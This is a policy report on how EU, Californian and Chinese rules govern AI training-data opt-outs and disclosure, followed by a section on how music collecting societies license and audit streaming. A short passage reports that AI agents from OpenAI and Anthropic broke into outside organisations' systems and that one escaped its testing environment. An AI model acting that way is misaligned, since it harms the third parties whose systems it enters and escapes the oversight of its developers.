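Ireland's data protection authority supervises many American technology companies and has delayed or limited AI training at two of them. In June 2024, Meta postponed a plan to train on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the authority asked it to. Two months later, the authority went to court over X's use of European users' posts to train its Grok models, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between May and August. Meta began its training in May 2025, with a simpler objection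 form, after a court in Cologne refused to block it.

These cases are among the clearest in which a European regulator has changed what went into a leading developer's training data. But the authority kept out one source of data for eleven months, and Meta continued its training runs without it, releasing Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 during the delay.

### What industry, rightsholders and open-access groups want

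AI companies generally like the opt-out and object to making it stricter. Wham (2026) wrote *Copyright & AI* for the CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. Wham warns the Commission that mandating ineffective opt-out mechanisms would make AI development in Europe much harder and more expensive, and urges it to support international standards. Supporting international standards is reasonable, since crawlers cross borders and a signal that only Europe recognises would burden everyone. It also suits the companies, because the IETF's work on them is so slow.

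*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out as a compromise, as long as reservations are standardised and machine-readable. Biga thinks "balance" is the wrong word for it, because easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for the people who own it, and no rule can maximise both. Biga adds that copyright would still protect authors against infringing output even if they could not refuse training. That protection would not help authors whose work improved a chatbot without being repeated in its output.

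Rightsholders object to having to opt out at all. In July 2025 a coalition of dozens of creators' and publishers' organisations called the AI Act's copyright measures a missed opportunity to protect them. The burden of opting out falls on the people with the least technical help. A commenter on Keller's post points out that most of the web predates the opt-out rules, so it carries no machine-readable refusal.

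Refusal can also harm publishers. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar's claim that publishers have a strong bargaining position against chatbot companies. Google uses the same bots to supply its search engine and its chatbot's live answers, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. Schrepel counts 34 assertions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The criticism applies mainly to live answers, since Google-Extended already lets a site refuse training without losing its place in search results.

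Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, wants broader freedom for public-interest research. It also supports a workable opt-out, because it fears that publishers who can't refuse AI companies selectively will close their sites to everyone. *Key Issues* (2026), its submission to the Commission, complains that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs, and the Commission has already had researchers study the feasibility of such a registry. The complaint about robots.txt is too sweeping, because the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed it in controlled tests.

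Open Future is concerned about who will control the signals. Keller warns that if no open standard emerges, companies such as Cloudflare could become gatekeepers that charge for each visit to pages that anyone can now read. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026) that a rash judgment in *Like Company* could push Europe towards a licensing economy that benefits non-European multinationals without giving creators real consent or a fair share of the money.

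These groups disagree about how easy it should be to opt out, but hardly anyone defends the current system. Pinsent Masons reports that both creators and AI developers have complained about the opt-out mechanisms.

### Whether developers collect anything different

No one has published a measurement of how much material developers have left out of their training data because of EU reservations. To show an effect, a researcher would need to compare what developers collected before and after the rules took effect, or compare reserved European pages with similar pages elsewhere. Only the developers have the data for either comparison.

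The leading training crawlers' compliance with opt-outs is weak evidence that the EU's rules have worked. In August 2023, two years before Article 53 took effect, OpenAI promised that GPTBot would obey robots.txt, and the promise applies in countries with no such law. The shared training signal of October 2026 also applies worldwide. European pressure may have encouraged it, since all four companies behind it had signed the Code, but American publishers were pressing for the same thing, and the two influences are hard to separate.

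In TollBit's figures, two chatbot fetchers broke the rules on a smaller share of European sites than of North American ones. This may reflect a regional difference, but these fetchers do not collect training data.

Even full compliance with opt-outs would have removed only a small part of the web from training data, since fewer than 4% of sites opted out in each of the countries Lawenda surveyed. Large news publishers opt out much more often, so opt-outs could reduce a model's supply of recent, edited journalism considerably more than its total volume of text. But these publishers' articles can still reach a training set indirectly, for example through older copies in Common Crawl.

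The AI Office could measure the opt-out's effect better than outside researchers can. The official form for the training-data summary asks providers to describe how they respect opt-outs, but not how many pages they removed as a result. A developer that filters its data by opt-out signals should be able to give that number by source and date of collection. If the number for Common Crawl were close to zero, the AI Office would know that the provider applied its opt-out policy only to pages it crawled itself.

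## What do provenance and disclosure rules reveal about training data?

A developer can count the pages it removed because of opt-outs only if it keeps records, and outsiders can see those records only if a law requires the developer to disclose them. Under the disclosure laws now in force, anyone can read a general description of the data behind many leading models. The AI Office can privately demand far more, and began doing so in August 2026. Almost all of this information reaches outsiders only after training has finished.

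### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record for the regional newspaper's river investigation would begin with the article's web address, the name of the crawler that fetched it, the date of the visit and the site's robots.txt rules that day. Later entries would show that software removed the menus and advertisements, deleted two duplicates, ran a quality filter and placed the text in a particular training set. A regulator could use this record to check for refusals and to see whether a filter for dangerous material had ever run on the article.

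Crawling and filtering software can log most such entries as it runs, though nobody could write them by hand for trillions of tokens. A record can also describe a whole dataset instead of each item in it. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a standard for dataset records, with fields for the issuer, the method and dates of collection, the licence, and where the issuer keeps its proof of consent.

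Records of training data's origins and licences are often poor. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that includes some of the people behind *Consent in Crisis*, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of them, and the sites' licence classifications had error rates above 50%. A developer who trusts those labels can breach a licence without knowing it.

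While the European Commission was drafting its disclosure form for the AI Act, Open Future (2024) proposed a version much closer to a provenance record. For each dataset, a developer would have stated the source, any licence and the purpose in training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. For scraped data, it would have listed the top 5% of domains, or the top 100,000, and explained how its crawlers chose pages. The Commission kept Open Future's categories of source and its principle that disclosure should cover every stage of training. But it replaced exact sizes with broad ranges, as Open Future complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

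| | Provenance record | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Origin of each item or dataset | Names of large public datasets and of the most heavily scraped domains |
| Terms | Licence or refusal for each item | Whether the developer bought licences, and its general policy on opt-outs |
| Dates | Day of each capture and use | Months when crawling began and ended |
| Changes | Every filter and edit | General account of how the developer removed illegal content |
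| Share of the training mix | Exact | None |

### The Commission's form, part by part

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that every provider of a general-purpose model must complete, including providers of openly licensed models. The form covers both protected and unprotected data used in pretraining and post-training.

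The general section lists the provider, the model, the date it went on sale, the month data collection ended and the languages in the data. For text, the provider selects one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, and the largest category, which OpenAI and Anthropic selected, has no upper limit.

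Providers must name and link to any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used in the same medium. They measure its size after filtering and may not split a dataset to stay under the threshold. Smaller datasets need only a general description. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a collection of 290 billion tokens, or roughly three million books, unnamed. Copyright owners may find this tolerable, because the largest collections probably contain most of their works. The rule is much less useful to a safety regulator, because a specialised dataset on virology would be far too small to need naming.

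Licensed data requires the least disclosure. The provider states whether it signed commercial licences with rightsholders and ticks the types of media they cover, without naming a licensor or giving an amount. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about contracts they have signed, but other authors and the public learn almost nothing. For private datasets from other suppliers, the provider gives names only if they are already public. A developer that replaced all its scraped text with licensed text would therefore have very little to report, so under this form a successful licensing market would reduce what the public learns about training data.

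The form requires the most detail about crawled data. Providers must name their crawlers, explain the crawlers' purpose and how they treat paywalls and robots.txt, state the months in which they collected data, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The requirement has confused companies, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. A developer that crawled 50 million domains would have to list 5 million of them, which the form allows it to do in a downloadable file.

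A regional newspaper could search such a file for its own address. If it found nothing, it could ask the provider, because the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about domains missing from the list. The list leaves out text that the provider downloaded from Common Crawl, which belongs under public datasets, so a newspaper's articles could be in the training set even if its address is not on the list.

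The provider states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services in general terms. For synthetic data, it names any models on the market that generated the data. It must also give information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones, with a general description of their training data where rightsholders need it. Without this rule, a developer could train a private model on pirated books, use it to write new text, and report only the new text. The last category covers scanned books and the work of paid human annotators.

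In the final section, on data processing, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable, or say whether it kept dangerous but legal material, such as published research on pathogens. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosure laws will not bring accountability while developers' practices, standards and reasons stay hidden. The Commission's form supports this criticism, because it shows where some of the data came from but little about why the developer kept it.

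### How the summaries scored

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla have graded the summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues divided the form into 242 checks, splitting the field for the provider's name and contact details, for example, into two. An evaluator scores each check 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, then multiplies the score by a weight for the check's importance. The team averages the results into two grades from A+ to F. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade measures whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it.

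The scoring method has some weaknesses. One person scores each summary and a second checks the result, which is less reliable than having two people score it separately, and the team chose the weights itself. The method treats optional fields as mandatory, so a provider that meets only the legal minimum loses marks. It also leaves out sections that do not apply to a model, which helps developers with simple data. Bria AI, an image-generation company that trains only on licensed pictures, has little to disclose and scores highly. The grades therefore measure the quality of the documents, and a low grade does not prove that a provider broke the law.

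By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64. A selection shows the range:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
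| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

All six of OpenAI's graded summaries have the same pair of grades, and all eight of Anthropic's got D+ for usefulness. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) concludes that if small teams can complete the form, rich companies can too. That is fair as a point about effort, but small open developers also have less to explain. The Swiss team behind Apertus, for example, lost no marks on crawling because it had no crawl of its own. A company that runs several crawlers, trains on its customers' conversations and faces lawsuits over its sources will find the form harder to complete and has more reasons to be vague.

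Providers had no such excuse for some omissions. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that no provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which monthly versions, so publishers could not check whether their pages were included. Mistral, among others, did not name its crawlers, so website owners could not use its summary to block them. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain filters for illegal content. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention child sexual abuse material.

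The researchers also struggled to find the documents. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google published one document per model family, which hides differences in how it trained the models. Anthropic published a separate summary for each model, which made it possible to compare them.

The Lab counts another 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it has found none. Google has 14 of them, Anthropic 6 and OpenAI 4, together more than half. The Lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful, because one summary can cover several models if their training content is the same. For instance, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would not need a separate one for Sol if it had built Sol from Luna without significant changes, though the Lab intends to treat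 such models as separate in future. The count may also be too low, because Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, two leading Chinese model families, are not on any of the Lab's lists.

### What changed once fines were possible

The duty to publish summaries took effect in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it, and the largest developers mostly ignored it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Dublin team searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. Some companies had put a paragraph or two about data in their model cards, the documents that accompany a release. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which listed general categories such as data from Google's business operations and workforce. In March an AI Office official said that larger providers were hesitant to share information while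 some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The Dublin team had found five summaries by January, though one of them, a Microsoft file, may not have been meant as a legal summary. The count reached 39 by 7 August, days after the AI Office gained the power to fine, and 80 by December. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published theirs. Some of the growth comes from new models and better searching, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines led companies to publish.

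The prospect of fines has done less to improve the quality of the summaries. In August the average grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the leading American developers still get similar grades. Companies have learned that they need to publish a summary, but they don't yet know how vague it can be before the AI Office rejects it. The AI Office can show them by ordering a provider to correct its summary. According to the Lab, the office is now investigating compliance.

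### The case for keeping data secret

When the AI Act became law, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Developers have a commercial reason for this secrecy. Rivals can buy similar chips and read the same research, so how a developer chooses, cleans and mixes its data is a large part of what makes one model better than another. A rival who knew the proportions of the mix could copy the result of many expensive experiments.

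The AI Act partly reflects this argument. Recital 107 requires the summary to be comprehensive rather than technically detailed and to take account of trade secrets, and the Commission decided that providers need not publish the exact mix of sources. The argument justifies keeping proportions and filtering methods secret, but it is much weaker for the items that the Dublin team found missing. The name of a declared crawler is hardly a secret because it already appears in website logs, and the month of a Common Crawl download would be of little use to a rival.

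Apart from competition, developers have a legal reason to keep quiet, because a list of domains would help authors prove copying in court. The Dublin team noticed that none of the summaries mentioned data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Providers have said little publicly about their reasons. In January, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

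A similar dispute has begun over safety tests. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they fear that the findings could reveal trade secrets. In both cases, protecting trade secrets is a reason to keep information from the public and competitors, but a poor reason to keep it from a regulator whose staff must treat it as confidential.

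### What the AI Office can demand in private

Providers must also keep technical documentation that they do not publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it includes details of how they developed the model, and they must give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, it covers where the training data came from, how much there was, how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and how much computation and time the training took. The documentation describes the data without listing each item, but it covers most of what the public summary leaves out, including the selection choices that Orr finds missing from public disclosure.

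Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* how the AI Office's powers build on one another. If the documents it demands are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using a programming interface or the source code. It can also require changes and, in extreme cases, order a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

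When the AI Office requests information, it must specify what it wants and set a deadline, and a company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. The maximum for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. These rules make a private answer more reliable than a public summary, although officials would still need technical checks on the data or the model to verify the answer. The AI Office's power to evaluate covers models and source code but does not mention training datasets, so the office would probably have to request data samples under its power to demand information.

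The AI Office prefers to settle questions through "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and uses its formal powers when these fail. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

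The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, by the Commission's account, the questions about copyright went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal inquiries. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name them. A company that ignores the request will receive another, and can be fined if it does not reply to that one.

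So the AI Office used a missing summary as a reason to request more information. That may be the form's most practical value to a regulator, since an empty field is easy to notice. But the requests covered copyright and safety separately. The safety questions concerned model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Virkkunen did not mention training data among them, even though the same documents could show what a dangerous model had learned from.

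The AI Office may not have enough people to read the answers closely. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that few of the office's staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A full provenance record for a 10-trillion-token dataset would overwhelm a team of that size unless it sampled the data or had software to search it.

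### California, Congress and China

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post a high-level summary of their datasets that covers 12 points. Several of these resemble the EU form, such as the sources, the use of synthetic data and the period of collection. Others go beyond the EU form by requiring developers to state whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and when the developer first used them in development. Outsiders could use those dates to estimate when a training run began, which no field in the EU form allows.

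The law is vaguer than the EU's about how much detail each answer needs. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. When it took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements that described their sources mainly in broad categories.

xAI sued to stop the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it would have to reveal any particular secret. The ruling helps the law survive, but for a reason that limits its use. A company can comply with a loosely worded duty without giving a secret away, and its readers will then learn little that they did not know.

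Two bills in Congress would make disclosure more precise. The CLEAR Act would require developers, before releasing a model, to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they used to train it. The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for the training records. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work. Owners could learn whether their own works were used without a public list, which would answer much of the trade-secret objection. Neither bill would give a safety regulator much information, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

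China's security requirements for generative AI services begin with the training data. A standards committee published them in 2024, and the government turned them into a national standard the following year. Before collecting from a source, a developer must assess a sample and exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer must check the material again after collection. Reviewers then draw at least 4,000 items at random from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass.

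The Chinese requirements also come close to requiring provenance records. A developer must hold the licence for open-source data, a valid contract for purchased data and collection records for data it gathers itself. It may not collect material that a website has blocked through robots.txt. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge companies, which must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launch. Outsiders can't easily confirm compliance, and ByteDance's crawler ignored robots.txt in the American university tests.

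China's checks come before training, which gives the state more leverage over what a model learns than the EU or California has. The state uses that leverage largely for censorship. The categories of harmful content begin with violations of "core socialist values", and most of the rest concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. A government could use the same method, a random sample of 4,000 items, for other purposes such as looking for instructions on building weapons, but a sample that small would almost certainly miss a small dangerous dataset among billions of items.

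### A run in progress, and a model that stays inside the company

In the EU, the training-data summary is due by the day the model reaches the market. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra at least three months after finishing data collection. If a provider keeps training a released model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. That is a long interval, given that Anthropic and OpenAI each release several models a year.

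| Rule | When the information is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | By the day of release | Everyone |
| EU technical documentation | On request | AI Office |
| California's AB 2013 | Before release to the public | Everyone |
| Chinese registration | Before launch of a public service | Internet regulator |

None of these rules requires a developer to report a dataset while training on it. The AI Office may still know that a run is under way from the notification that the European Commission requires for the most advanced models. The office could then ask about the data, but it is less clear whether the developer would have to answer. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company in the middle of a run could argue that it is not yet a provider of that model. It would gain little from this argument if it hoped to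 sell the model in Europe a few months later, because the same officials would then review its documents.

The argument is stronger for a model that the company never sells. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model does not count as placed on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps researchers plan experiments probably meets that description, but one that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot may not. The courts have not ruled on the question. California's law covers only systems for members of the public, and the Chinese rules exempt companies that offer no service to the public in mainland China.

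In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. One of the agents, from OpenAI, had escaped its testing environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

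The synthetic-data field in the EU form can indirectly reveal information about internal models. If a company uses an unreleased model to write training text for a model it later sells, it has to include information about the unreleased model in the summary for the one on sale. A regulator could learn from that summary that a stronger internal model exists, and something about its training data. The Dublin team found the answers in this field as unclear as those elsewhere in the summaries, but the AI Office could ask about this field in its next request.

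## How do music collecting societies license and check the use of millions of songs?

Music streaming services must disclose far more about the works they use than AI developers must. Every month, more than 60 streaming and download services send the Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC), a non-profit organisation in Nashville, a report of what their American users played, and pay for the songs. Collecting societies have licensed music since the 1850s. Their records are the best available evidence on whether companies comply when they must report and pay for millions of works, and on how much of the money does not reach the owners.

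### From registration to payment

A recorded track involves two copyrights. Songwriters and their publishers usually own the song, and a record company usually owns the recording. In the United States, ASCAP and BMI license public performances of songs, for example on the radio or in a bar. The MLC licenses the right to copy songs for streaming and downloads, called the "mechanical" right. SoundExchange collects royalties for recordings played on satellite and internet radio. Germany's GEMA handles both performance and mechanical rights in songs, and like Sweden's STIM it now offers licences to AI companies.

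The work follows much the same order everywhere:

1. Songwriters and publishers join a society, authorise it to license their songs and register who owns what share of each one.
2. The society, a court or a public board sets a tariff.
3. A bar, broadcaster or streaming service buys a blanket licence and can then play anything in the catalogue without asking.
4. The user reports what it played. Streaming services log every play, but a bar usually reports nothing, so the society estimates its music from radio logs, set lists and surveys.
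5. The society bills the user, matches the plays to songs and pays the owners.

A tariff can be a flat fee, a price per copy or a share of revenue. Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026) lists two of the American rates for 2027. A college radio station will pay $213 for the songs of two smaller societies, SESAC and Global Music Rights. Anyone who sells a download or a record will pay 13.6 cents per song or 2.62 cents per minute, whichever is more. Streaming services pay a share of revenue, at rates the three federal judges on the Copyright Royalty Board set for five years at a time.

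The MLC's *Annual Report 2025* describes a 75-day cycle. After the month ends, a service has 15 days to send its usage data if it wants an invoice, or 45 days to send the data together with its payment. The MLC pays the owners by day 75.

### A songwriter's share of one month's streaming

Suppose a service has a million American subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and together they play 500 million tracks. In 2026 the headline rate for songs is 15.3% of revenue, or $1.53 million of the service's $10 million.

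That sum covers both rights in the song, so the service first subtracts what it pays ASCAP, BMI and the other performance societies. If that is $600,000, The MLC receives $930,000, or 0.186 cents per play. A song with a million plays earns $1,860. If two people wrote it equally, each is owed $930, and a writer whose publisher keeps a quarter receives $697.50. The song also earns about $1,200 through the performance societies, before they deduct their costs. This example leaves out the minimum payments in the real formula.

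The writer's royalty depends heavily on how much revenue the service counts. If the service treated $1 of each $10 subscription as payment for something other than music, the amount due for songs would fall to $1.377 million. The performance societies would still take $600,000, so The MLC's share would drop to $777,000 and the writer's would fall by about a sixth, to about $583.

The MLC deducts nothing from royalties, because American law makes the services pay its running costs separately. Most other societies take a commission. GEMA is cutting its commission on online music from 10% to 7% by 2027, according to Creative Industries News' *STIM to provide AI companies with the first collective AI license*.

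### Finding users who do not pay

Societies look for unlicensed bars in business directories and concert listings. They write to the bars they find and sometimes send an investigator to note the songs played on a particular evening. If a bar still refuses to buy a licence, the song owners sue. American courts normally award at least $750 per infringed song, so an evening with ten songs can cost a bar $7,500 plus legal fees. Nobody knows how many venues go undetected, but those that societies find have a strong reason to buy a licence.

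Streaming services are easier to find because they need the public to know about them. In 2025 The MLC rejected applications for the blanket licence from 11 companies. It also sent default notices to 13 licensed services, mostly for missed payments and in three cases for missing usage reports. Eleven of them, including iHeartMedia, fixed the problem, and The MLC terminated the licences of the other two, Napster and the smaller Music Health. Since 63 services held the licence in March 2026, roughly one in five had defaulted within a year. The MLC usually knows about a default at once because a payment or a report has failed to arrive.

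### Underpayment by services that report

According to SoundExchange's *2026 BES Memo* (2025), companies that supply background music to businesses owe 14.75% of their gross proceeds and calculate the amount themselves, because SoundExchange sends no invoices. A service can therefore report on time and still pay too little, and audits are the main check on its figures.

According to its *DSP Audits* page, The MLC may audit each streaming service once every three years, covering up to three years of payments. An independent accountant with experience of music royalties does the audit, and the service must provide access to its records. In January 2024 The MLC notified 49 services, including Spotify, Apple, Amazon and Google, that it intended to audit their payments for 2021 to 2023. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the page lists no findings. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026)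 announced a further round of audit notices in February.

The penalty for underpaying is mild. Under terms that the Copyright Royalty Board (2026) issued for one group of licences, the payer pays for an audit only if it underpaid by 10% or more overall. A company that paid 5% too little would owe the shortfall but not the cost of the audit.

The largest dispute is over audiobooks. In March 2024 Spotify reclassified its American Premium subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, and it now attributes part of each subscription to audiobooks before calculating song royalties. *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says* (Boles, 2026) reports an estimate from the newsletter The Ankler that the change saved Spotify about $592 million in two and a half years. The MLC sued in May 2024. Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026) explains that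 a federal judge accepted in January 2025 that Premium is a bundle, because 15 hours of audiobooks a month have more than token value. The MLC now argues that Spotify overvalues the audiobooks. Spotify complained that The MLC had singled it out while ignoring other services with similar practices, but in September 2026 the judge dismissed that defence, finding that The MLC has no duty to pursue every service at once.

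The total royalties that services reported to The MLC fell from $1.07 billion for 2023 to $944 million for 2025. Spotify's bundle is probably part of the reason.

The MLC is also suing Pandora over its free radio service. Listeners to personalised radio cannot choose particular tracks, and such services generally need only a performance licence (Complete Music Update, 2026). According to Music Business Worldwide's *The MLC and Pandora clash in opposition briefs*, the dispute is over whether the service is interactive enough that Pandora owes mechanical royalties on all of its streams.

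SoundExchange has had similar disputes over recordings. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Music Choice v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2026) recounts that SoundExchange accused Music Choice, which supplies background music to businesses, of leaving out revenue that also came from its subscription services. SoundExchange's biggest claim was for $150 million from the satellite broadcaster SiriusXM. Radio Ink's *Judge Strips SoundExchange of Legal Power to Enforce Royalties* reports that a federal court dismissed the case because the Copyright Act does not let SoundExchange sue over underpayment. SoundExchange appealed and, in December 2025, gave notice that it would audit SiriusXM's payments for 2022 to 2024. Unless the appeal succeeds, the audit could establish how much SiriusXM owes but leave SoundExchange with no way to collect it. The MLC can sue because the 2018 law that created the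 licence gives it that power.

In these cases, the companies and the societies disagree mainly about which revenue counts and which streams need a licence, not about hidden plays. They can argue about this in such detail because the usage records exist.

The records also make it possible to correct old bills. The Copyright Royalty Board did not finalise its rates for 2021 and 2022 until August 2023, so the services had been paying at older rates, not evading payment. Billboard's *Songwriters & Publishers Due Nearly $400M After Final Streaming Royalty Rate Determination* reports that they had underpaid by $419.2 million. Without detailed reports, nobody could have worked out who was owed that money.

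### Money without a known owner

A streaming service knows the title and performer of a recording but often not who wrote the song. The MLC's software searches for the song in a database of more than 52 million works. Staff check the songs it cannot match, and members can propose matches. The MLC repeats the search every month as new registrations arrive.

| Year of streaming | Royalties matched to a song at first | Matched by March 2026 |
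|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 83.1% | 93.9% |
| 2022 | 84.9% | 93.4% |
| 2023 | 85.3% | 92.9% |
| 2024 | 84.3% | 91.4% |
| 2025 | 84.5% | 88.6% |

The first search's match rate has stayed at about 85% since 2022 although the database has kept growing, probably because new recordings appear as fast as owners register old songs. Even after a song is matched, its owners must claim their shares before they can be paid. By March 2026 The MLC still held $477 million from streaming in 2021 to 2024, or about 14% of the royalties that services had reported for those years. Of this, $253 million was for songs it could not identify and $204 million was for unclaimed shares of known songs. Ownership disputes and similar problems held up the rest.

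The situation was worse before the blanket licence, when each service did its own matching and kept the royalties it could not pay out. Twenty-one services later transferred about $397 million of these royalties to the MLC, mostly for 2018 to 2020, and the MLC had distributed 60% of that by June 2026.

Running The MLC, which has more than 180 staff, costs its licensees $40.2 million for 2025, or 4.26% of the royalties they reported. Streaming services have spent a quarter of a billion dollars on The MLC since its creation, according to *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from their trade association, DIMA. The cost is modest for a system that handles billions of plays a month, but the services already kept digital logs before The MLC existed.

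### Public limits on the societies' power

Most public oversight of music licensing protects users from the societies. A society that controls most of the songs on the radio can demand very high fees, so in 1941 the US Justice Department used competition law to bring ASCAP and BMI under court-supervised settlements called consent decrees. The decrees have changed several times since. They require both societies to license anyone who applies and to treat similar users alike, while members can still license their songs directly. If a society and a user cannot agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets one, and the user may play the music in the meantime.

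These "rate court" cases can last for years. In February 2026 an appeals court rejected the 0.5% rate that a judge had set for BMI's songs at concerts between 2018 and 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Concert Promoters Nix ‘Unreasonable’ Rights Rate on Appeal* (2026) reports that the court found the rate unreasonable and objected that the judge had applied it to an unprecedented range of concert revenue. Promoters still did not know what they owed more than three years after the period ended.

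The Justice Department has reviewed the decrees more than once. Techdirt's *DOJ Makes Smart Decision On Music Licensing* (2016) defends the outcome of a long review that left the decrees unchanged. Officials also concluded that a society must license a whole song even if one co-writer belongs to a rival society. BMI challenged that reading in court and won, so a bar may need licences from several societies to play one song.

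The European Union relies on general rules in its 2014 directive on collective rights management. Societies must base tariffs on objective criteria, publish annual accounts of what they collect and deduct, and normally pay members within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected the money. Members may withdraw their rights, and societies can require no more than six months' notice. Users must report what they played. National authorities supervise the societies.

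ASCAP must license every applicant, so it can dispute the price of a use but cannot stop it. The MLC's licence is compulsory for song owners too, so a songwriter cannot keep a song off a qualifying service, and The MLC can end a licence only if the service defaults. This matters for anyone who hopes to control a technology through licensing, because the American societies can track use in detail and enforce a price but cannot veto a use.

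### Owners who never joined

An ordinary society can license only its members' works, which leaves gaps in any blanket licence. The Nordic countries solved this in the 1960s with extended collective licensing. If a society represents enough of the owners in a field, the law extends its agreements to similar works by non-members. The non-members are entitled to payment on the same terms, and they can refuse to have their works included.

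| Kind of licence | Example | Position of an owner who never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | ASCAP | The licence leaves the owner's songs out |
| Extended | Kopinor in Norway | The licence covers the owner's works unless the owner opts out |
| Compulsory | The MLC | The licence covers the owner's songs, and the owner cannot opt out |

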